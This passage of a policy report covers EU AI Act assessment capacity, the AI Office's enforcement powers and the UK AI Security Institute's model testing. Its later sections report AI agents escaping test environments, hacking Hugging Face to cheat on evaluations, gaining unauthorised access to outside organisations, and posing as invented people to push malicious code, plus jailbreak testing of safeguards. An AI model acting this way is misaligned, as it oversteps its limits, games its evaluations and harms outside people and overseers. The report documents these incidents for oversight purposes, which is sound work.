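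Under the second, more immediate shortcut, bodies already notified under the Section A product laws may assess the AI in those products without a designation under the AI Act for 18 months from July 27, 2026. They may do so only if their existing notification included an assessment of their independence, competence and staffing against four paragraphs of Article 31, one of which concerns expertise in AI. An authority that approved a lift inspection body some years ago may never have checked its AI expertise, so it is unclear how many bodies qualify.

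Bodies that use this power must apply for a full designation by January 28, 2028, six months before the rules for regulated products begin. The preamble says the power lasts 18 months, while Article 43 sets only the application deadline. If the 18-month limit applies, a body still waiting for a decision in February 2028 would have to stop using the power just as demand peaks.

The interim power covers only products, so it does not help providers of biometric systems. The rules for biometric systems start in December 2027, eight months before those for products, and their providers depend entirely on newly designated bodies.

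### How many bodies and authorities exist

Article 35 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies, which it does for all product laws in a database called NANDO. Probably very few bodies, and possibly none, had a designation under the AI Act at the end of 2026. The codes that every notification must use became law only in July. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, expected the designation procedures to start in early 2027 if legislators acted swiftly. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the amendments, listed delays in designating assessment bodies as a reason for changing the law.

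A body also cannot get a designation in a country without a notifying authority. Member states had to appoint one, along with a market surveillance authority, by August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, counted nine of the 27 states that had both as of June 17, 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Six, including Austria and Belgium, had none of these.

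In July, Germany's upper house cleared the law that makes the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor, according to *KI-MIG* (2026), a press release from TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies. Poland's bill had passed the lower house in June.

The count of nine may be too high, and an authority that has been appointed is not necessarily operating. Denmark is included because a law in force since August 2025 names its authorities, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on August 6 that the country had still not designated its national supervisor. The Danish law may cover only part of the Act. Similarly, by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese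 business outlet Yicai. None of these counts shows whether the authorities have adequate staff and budgets, which the Act requires.

The gap also affects the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, which all 27 member states have named. If an equality body suspects that the CV program discriminates and the documents do not settle the matter, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. Under the 2026 amendments, it also requests the documents through that authority. In a country without a market surveillance authority, the equality body has nobody to send either request to under the Act.

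### Places to test, and what their results count for

The EU has funded sites where developers can test AI, whether or not the law requires an outside assessment. The best equipped are the four sectoral Testing and Experimentation Facilities: agrifoodTEF for farming and food, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing, TEF-Health for health care and CitCom.ai for cities. Each is a network of sites in several countries. The Commission and member states have financed them since January 2023, with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. Unless the funders renew it, the money will run out around the time the first high-risk rules begin.

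TEF-Health, a facility coordinated from the Charité hospital in Berlin, offers to test, validate and document medical AI. Its *AI Act compliance for health AI* lists the services a developer can buy and matches them to the Act article by article. The list does not include how many systems have been tested or how many did badly, which would be better evidence of capacity.

A report from one of these facilities has no legal effect of its own. The provider can include it in the technical documentation, and a notified body may find it persuasive. But the facility cannot issue an AI Act certificate, and a bad result does not keep a product off the market.

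*Regulatory sandboxes* carry more legal weight. In a sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the national authority. Each member state must have at least one in operation by August 2, 2027, a year after the original deadline, though several states may share one. Lithuania has already run pilots. The EU's AI Office may add a sandbox for the systems it supervises, which the Commission proposed to start from 2028. Small companies have priority access to that sandbox.

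When a provider leaves a sandbox, the authority can give it an exit report and written proof of what it did there. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take these "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. A provider that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage. The exit report does not replace the conformity assessment, so a CV program that did well in a sandbox would still need the same declaration as any other.

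Developers may also collect data by testing high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, but these tests do not count as approval. The amendments extended this option, previously limited to Annex III uses, to products under Section A. They also let member states set up similar schemes for vehicles and other products in Section B.

The *Union AI testing support structures* in Article 84 serve the authorities instead of the developers. The Commission must designate at least one, but the Act sets no deadline. Their job is to test systems at the request of market surveillance authorities or the Commission, develop new test methods and give independent technical advice. If a national authority doubted the CV company's claim of 88.5 percent accuracy but had nobody who could check it, it could send the program to such a structure. The authority could then use the results as evidence to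 order a correction or a withdrawal, which the testers cannot do. This may be the most useful facility for small countries, because few of them will want to employ specialists in every kind of AI.

### What happened with medical devices

The EU recently went through a shortage of notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation, which applied from May 2021, tightened the rules for devices and made every notified body apply for a new designation. According to figures the Commission used in its proposal to postpone the deadlines, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for certificates by October 2022, and the bodies had issued 1,990, about one for every four applications. About three dozen bodies were designated at the time, so each had received more than 200 applications on average.

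Most of the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In 2023 legislators extended the transition to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others, because hospitals might otherwise have lost access to devices they relied on.

The shortage of assessors explains only part of these figures. Some manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files, and some applications were recent. The AI Act's transition is also gentler, because the Act largely exempts systems already on sale. The precedent is still worrying. Medical-device bodies fell far behind despite decades of experience and settled standards. Many of the same organisations will now assess AI systems too, and the extended device deadlines fall on either side of August 2028, so these bodies will have to divide their staff between the two.

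Based on this experience, Team-NB warns that less than two years may remain both to designate the bodies and to assess the devices. Its members would benefit from an easier procedure, but the time estimate does not depend on their interests.

### A rough calculation of capacity

Whether there will be enough assessors depends on how many systems need assessment, how many days each assessment takes and how many qualified people are available. Public figures for these are not yet sufficient for a forecast, so the values below are mostly assumptions, meant to show which factor matters most.

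| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that need an outside assessment by August 2, 2028 | 2,000 | Assumption |
| Assessor-days per system | 25 | Assumption |
| Qualified assessors in all bodies together | 100 | Assumption |
| Days a year that each can spend on first assessments | 120 | Assumption |
| Start of designation procedures | Early 2027 | Team-NB |
| Time from application to designation | 12 months | Assumption |
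| Start of the rules for regulated products | August 2, 2028 | European Union |

The work amounts to 2,000 × 25 = 50,000 assessor-days. The assessors supply 100 × 120 = 12,000 days a year, so they would need a little over four years.

If only newly designated bodies could do the work, they would start in about February 2028 and have six months, or 6,000 assessor-days. They would finish 240 of the 2,000 systems, or 12 percent. If existing bodies use the interim power from January 2027 and can continue without a break, they have 19 months and would finish 760 systems, or 38 percent. The EU would need about 263 assessors to finish all 2,000 in 19 months.

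Under more favourable assumptions of 1,000 systems at 15 days each, the work falls to 15,000 days, and bodies using the interim power would finish in 15 months. Newly designated bodies alone would complete only 400 of the 1,000. Under both sets of assumptions, the interim power more than doubles the number of systems finished on time, so the unclear wording about when it ends is rather important.

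Capacity is probably lower than the formula's estimate, because the formula treats assessors as interchangeable. A specialist in medical images cannot take over a queue of voice-recognition systems, and a body could not take them on without the right designation under the codes. Late standards would increase both the number of systems to assess, because more providers would lose the option of self-assessment, and the days needed for each, because assessors would have less agreed material to test against. But providers may rush to sell their systems before the rules start, which would shorten the queue.

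### Certifiers paid by the companies they assess

The provider chooses and pays its notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for giving conformity assessment to private bodies hired by the companies they assess. A strict assessor may lose customers to a lenient one, and the people harmed by a bad system do not choose or pay the assessor.

The Act has several safeguards against this. Article 31 sets rules on independence and consultancy. A provider must also declare that it has not filed the same application with another body, which prevents it from trying several at once. The notifying authority can restrict or withdraw a designation, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. A body that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Recital 126, reproduced on DATUREX's *Recital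 126* page, also calls for suitable cybersecurity, which matters because assessors will hold other companies' data and perhaps their models.

These rules deal well with open conflicts of interest, such as an assessor who also advises the client. They do less about an assessor's unstated wish to keep a client, since a provider can still choose a body with a reputation for leniency at the start. They also depend on supervision by national authorities, many of which are only now being set up.

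The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while it held a quality-system approval from the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or inspect devices, though they had to act on signs that a device might not meet the requirements. The Medical Device Regulation has since made unannounced audits compulsory. The AI Act requires periodic audits of the quality system and allows extra tests during them, but it does not require any audits to be unannounced. An AI provider could therefore prepare a compliant version of its system for a scheduled audit, although the Act's logging requirements would make this harder to hide.

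The shortage both eases and worsens this problem. A body with a two-year queue has little reason to fear losing one client, so it can be strict. But it also has strong reason to finish quickly, and a client with a launch date will press it to do so.

Public funding would end providers' payments to assessors but would tie the number of assessors to government budgets, whereas fees grow with demand. The 2026 amendments contain a partial alternative. For high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision that need outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly but no longer hires it, and the Commission can withdraw the task if the body does it badly. The arrangement does not cover systems under national supervision, whose providers will still choose their own assessors.

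## The European AI Office and general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, the most advanced general-purpose models need no assessment by a notified body, certificate or CE mark. The developer evaluates its own model, and the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand the evidence, run its own tests on the model and request changes. The Office has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. As of late November, it was known to have used them only to request information.

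### Which models Article 55 covers

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

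The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations) to train it. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The operation count is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can apply it before anybody has tested the model.

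A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These rules apply to any provider that offers its model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

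Providers in this group must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, or red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider that finds its model can break into a company network must document the result and reduce the risk. Article 55 does not set a maximum number of successful break-ins. It also does not require an outsider to run the test, as Schwab and colleagues point out.

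### From a question to a fine

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.

Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. An ordinary interface lets testers send prompts and read the responses, as a customer would. Deeper access might, for instance, let them test the model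 without the developer's filters.

Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

Article 101 allows fines for providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently refuse information or access, give misleading answers, ignore a requested measure or break the rules for these models. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (also reported in Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, because 3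 percent would be only €3 million.

The consequences of a failed evaluation come from Articles 93 and 101. Schwab and colleagues attribute them to Article 55(2), which instead deals with how providers can demonstrate compliance. The difference matters because a bad test result isn't an offence in itself. A provider that discovers a dangerous capability, documents it and adds effective safeguards has done what Article 55 requires.

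### Outside evaluators and the Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Its safety and security chapter goes further than Article 55 by requiring signatories to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in model testing, as well as proper information security. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

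A signatory may do without external evaluators in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the full risk process. The new model must not score higher on the relevant benchmarks or create materially different risks, and the provider must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous.
- The provider looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

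Under both exceptions, the provider is the first to judge whether it qualifies. The exception for failed searches could matter most for biological and chemical risks, where few people have both the subject knowledge and the testing skills. A provider could also make its search fail by offering unattractive terms, although the AI Office can ask about this afterwards.

The Office is working on criteria for who counts as a qualified, independent evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The scores would help the Office decide how far to trust an evaluation but would not amount to accreditation. In its *Call for participants*,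 the Commission also seeks expert advice on "embedded" evaluations, in which outside evaluators would presumably work inside the developer.

Under Article 55(2), only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, so signing the Code does not. Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and there is still none for general-purpose models. According to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission can therefore still ask a signatory to show that its testing was good enough, without having to rebut a legal presumption. This seems right, because a signature is a promise about future conduct and provides no evidence about any particular model.

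Signing a code still has advantages. The Commission must take a provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and a provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. The news agency Agence Europe reported more than 30 recipients, in an article linked in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The questions covered protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler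 leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission also asked about copyright.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the EU's new rules on AI systems, the recipient may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer must be correct. Article 91 does not make this distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for not complying with a request under Article 91. It is therefore uncertain how much pressure these first letters put on a provider that preferred not to answer.

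Further requests concerned a series of incidents during testing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

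According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission wanted to know about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on another incident. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The breach looks fairly simple to prove. However, the reporting duty had applied since August 2025, and the power to fine began only in August 2026, so the Commission might have to argue that OpenAI's failure to report continued past that date.

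Access to models has also been slow. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) described a delay that would undermine any attempt to test a model before the public uses it. Anthropic may have given access voluntarily, and the access does not show that the Office has evaluated a model under Article 92.

### Do the powers reach a model that is still in testing?

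The incidents have exposed a dispute about the Act's scope, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and lawyers quoted by the press argue that it therefore does not cover the companies' internal tests. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but a closed test is harder to classify when an agent escapes from it, because the agent affects real systems although nobody planned a real-world test.

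The Commission takes the broader view, telling Soares that providers' duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That reading suits the purpose of Article 55, since a developer can hardly manage the risk of losing control of a model if the work starts only at release. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around when a product enters the market. The terms "withdraw" and "recall" in Article 93 fit this description, because a model can be recalled only after it has been put on the market.

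The answer may depend on whether the model is already sold in the EU. One of the two OpenAI models was its flagship Sol, according to Stan, and a company could not easily invoke the exclusion for a model it already sold there. The Commission's position is weaker for an unreleased model. Until a court rules on the point, a provider has an argument for resisting requests about internal testing.

### Staff, contractors and advisers

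Stan reported that the unit that handles these powers had 36 people in July 2026. The whole AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on innovation policy, research funding and other matters. The Office has no independent budget and gets its money through the Commission, including from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme for digital technology.

The unit has 36 staff, so if more than 30 providers received requests, it has roughly one person for each. Most of those providers may not have a model with systemic risk, but the staff also include people who draft legal letters and guidance. Suppose a third of the staff, 12 people, could each test models for 200 days a year, or 2,400 person-days in total. If testing one model took five people 20 days for each of four risk areas, or 400 person-days, they could test six models a year. These figures are assumptions,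 but several would have to be far too pessimistic for the unit to be able to test every major release itself.

The Office therefore buys in expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance worth about €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Five covered areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
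- wider social risks

The sixth lot was for software to test AI agents. Spread evenly over three years, the money comes to about €500,000 per lot a year, enough for a small specialist team. METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has the contract on loss of control.

In November 2026, the consultancy Capgemini took the lead of a consortium for assessing AI safety and cyber risk, according to *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026). The article suggests that the programme could lead to mandatory audits before powerful models go into use. Such audits would probably require new legislation, since Article 55 does not require the Commission's approval before release.

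Contractors give the Office skills it would struggle to recruit, but it needs enough experts of its own to specify the tests and challenge the results. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, according to Mätzler. It can also draw on the scientific panel, whose independent experts the Commission appointed in June 2026. The panel can issue a formal alert about a systemic risk, which gives the Office grounds for an evaluation. Its members have already contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. On November 23, the members were still deciding the scope of their first projects on evaluations and the main areas of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

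In its 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission committed to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, which may lead to a larger testing facility. Schwab and colleagues count this commitment among the provisions that build institutions without imposing a duty on any provider. The lack of a duty matters less in the EU than elsewhere because Article 55 already imposes one. Until the facility opens, the Office has to test models with its present staff and contractors.

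### More work from the July 2026 amendments

The European Union expanded the Office's duties in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began. The Office now exclusively supervises AI *systems* built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group develops both. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, as defined in EU digital services law. There are exceptions for systems built on a company's own model, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions.

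A national authority supervises the hypothetical CV-screening program if the company behind it licenses a model from an unrelated developer, but the AI Office supervises a hiring tool that the model's developer sells itself. A national authority that suspects a breach involving such a tool can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

The Office's powers over these systems are stronger in some respects than its powers over the models underneath them:

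| Power | General-purpose models | AI systems under the Office's supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Request under Article 91 | Simple request or binding decision |
| Examine the technology | Access through interfaces or other means, including source code | Order to give access and explanations |
| Inspect premises | Not in Articles 91 to 93 | Enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff |
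| Fine | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | The same for most breaches; up to 7 percent or €35 million for prohibited practices |
| Impose daily penalties | Not in Article 101 | Up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover |

A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model is such a system, so the Office could inspect the developer's European premises when investigating the chatbot. It may use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act, which seems to include a case about the model. But inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, and the largest developers train and test their models mainly in the United States.

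The procedure for these investigations is not yet final. Draft rules from October would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year limitation period for fines, to a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. This would help a small team with many pending cases, but companies would face years of uncertainty.

The Commission is responsible for the outside assessment of high-risk systems that the Office supervises, but this should add little testing work because notified bodies do the assessments on the Commission's behalf. Schwab and colleagues write instead that the Office performs them itself. The number of cases may also be small because, among systems built on a company's own model, the exception for regulated products leaves mainly biometric tools, such as emotion recognition.

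Recital 29 of the amending regulation calls for adequate human, financial and technical resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The new Article 64(3) makes part of this binding, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". It therefore sets no number of posts and leaves the decision to the annual budget negotiations. The Office can recover its enforcement costs from a company that breaks the rules on AI systems, but only after proving the breach, so it cannot use that money to pay the investigators it needs to find the breach in the first place.

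### Whether the Office can act, and whether it will

Schwab and colleagues conclude that only the EU's evaluation body can act on its findings. This is correct as a reading of the law, since no other institute in their sample can test a model, request its withdrawal and impose a fine for refusal. Their comparison leaves out the United States and China.

The finding also depends on how each government divides responsibilities among its institutions. The powers in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 formally belong to the Commission, and the AI Office is one of its departments. In a country where an institute tests models and a separate ministry enforces the law, the institute would count as powerless even if the ministry acted on every result. South Korean law, for instance, requires developers to carry out evaluations, but the country's safety institute cannot enforce that duty.

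Because the Office is part of the Commission, its tests can lead directly to sanctions, but the Commission's other interests could also influence its decisions. Uuk notes that the Commission wants US support for a global agreement on AI and that most of the companies it might fine are American. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against leading developers politically fragile.

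The Commission has sounded determined in public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers on September 11 to get their models under control and mentioned recalls as a last resort. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise to use them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil-society groups and members of parliament urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to verify what companies report about their computing use and test results.

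Enforcement began less than four months ago, too recently to conclude that the Commission will never go further. Asking questions first is a sensible way to build a case that will survive in court. But the Office can evaluate a systemic risk without waiting for complete answers, and models that have hacked outside organisations seem to be strong candidates for evaluation.

Even if an evaluation produced alarming results, the Commission would find it difficult to decide what to do, because each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk under the Code and the Act supplies no pass mark to compare them with. To request measures against a systemic risk, the Commission would have to show that its concern is "serious and substantiated", and defend that judgement before the Court of Justice if the provider challenged it. A provider could also switch off the model and carry on with another,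 as the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit warned. The Office would then have to start again with a model it had not tested.

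## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute: testing without legal powers

The AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing advanced AI models. Its technical experts outnumber the entire staff of the EU unit that enforces the rules on such models, and it has often tested models before their release. But it has no legal power over developers. They decide whether to give it a model, and no law makes them wait for its results or act on them.

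### History and resources

In mid-2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the institute's progress reports, it had started pre-deployment testing by February 2024 and had more than 30 technical researchers by May. Late that year, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

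The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted more work on crime and national security, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would therefore be unlikely to test the hypothetical CV-screening program, even if applicants suspected discrimination.

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, though that figure covers the whole national programme. By comparison, the European Commission's contracts for outside help with model testing are worth about €9 million in total. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office,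 2026). The announcement did not give the institute's share of that money.

Many of the staff used to work for the companies whose models they now test. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led a team at OpenAI and also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Such staff bring knowledge of how developers build models that a government could hardly find elsewhere, but the institute's independence depends partly on how they handle ties to their former employers.

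### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. The institute signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. British law does not specify which version of a model the testers should get or for how long, so the institute and the developer have to negotiate both. A developer that plans to release a model in three weeks can offer at most three weeks of pre-deployment access.

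The kind of access matters as much as its length. Customers normally use a model behind *classifiers*, filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Developers let the institute switch some of these off, so testers can measure what the model can do instead of what the filters allow.

The institute tests cyber capabilities with separate tasks, such as finding a weakness in a piece of code, and with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an AI agent works alone through many steps of an attack. The score depends heavily on how much computing the testers pay for. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, a single attempt will probably fail and suggest that the agent can't do the task, while 50 attempts give a 92 percent chance of at least one success. In July 2026, the institute warned that cheap tests may understate the risk and that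 "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

In a typical *human uplift* study, researchers give the same task to two randomly chosen groups of non-experts. One group can use the model, and the other has only ordinary sources such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between their success rates.

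Suppose 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 6 of 40 without it. The success rate doubles from 15 to 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the model may have had no effect. With four times as many people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 24 points. Studies that large are hard to fit into the weeks before a release, especially if they take place in a real laboratory.

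In tests of safeguards, the protections stay on and the testers try to get past them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm. The most useful discovery for an attacker is a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on many forbidden requests. The testers record how long they need to find one.

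The institute briefs the government and reports its findings to the developer, which can fix a weakness before release. It tells the public less, and for its first two years it shared its results mainly with government and companies.

### What the institute has found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public overview and drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Models completed 9 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and, according to the institute, 50 percent two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5 percent to over 40 percent, according to a summary by the law firm CMS.

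In biology, models outscored researchers with doctorates on tests of knowledge and experiment design. The encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute* quotes a finding that models were "helping non-experts succeed at lab work" that they could not do before. This is stronger evidence of danger than the test scores, because answering questions about an experiment is much easier than carrying one out.

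Safeguards also improved. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But testers could still bypass every system's protections in some way. Every system would have failed a legal requirement of "no known bypass". No such requirement exists, so a press release could present the same results as part of "huge strides".

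These figures were soon out of date. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the latest models were well above that trend. AI minister Kanishka Narayan repeated the finding to parliament in September (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). At one doubling every five months, the length grows about 12-fold in a year and a half. The institute also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

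### The test that reached the open internet

On July 28, 2026, the AI Security Institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute's *Incident Report* describes the evaluation, which compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

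In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and posed as them to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent), 1 of the 35 with Sol (3 percent) and none of the 44 with the other five models. These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way, partly because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions on the software platform GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt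 also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by the intended route, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Unlike the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face that same month, they did not break out of anything. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It had accepted this risk with weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough. The behaviour began on July 25. The institute's general security monitoring eventually detected it, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

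A laboratory that tests for dangerous capabilities runs the strongest models with the fewest protections, so it can cause the harm it is testing for. Cutting off internet access would reduce the danger but make the test less like a real attack. As a compromise, the institute has chosen finer controls on network traffic, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also plans an independent review by METR, the US evaluator, but had not agreed its scope when it published the report.

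Other facilities will face the same problem, including the AI Office's contractors and the testing structures the EU has yet to designate. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, would offer limited reassurance, because a laboratory could meet the standard and measure an agent's skill accurately but still fail to stop the agent from attacking someone outside.

### Access withheld and restored

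In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company had never bypassed the institute before. Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had checked them. A US official gave Politico the reason: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

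The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, could acknowledge the lack of access but could not end it, so ministers had to negotiate with Washington. On October 12 Narayan announced that pre-release testing would continue, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that evaluations of the latest models were under way. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan was "very confident" about the latest models but warned against assuming it would be permanent when relying on "someone else's technology" (Stan, 2026, in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

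The institute has no power to enforce its findings, just as it has none to require access. If it had tested Mythos 5.1 and found something alarming, it could have told Anthropic, ministers and the public, but it could not have delayed the release or required a change. In October, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Ignoring this advice would not have broken any law.

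### Cooperation or compulsion

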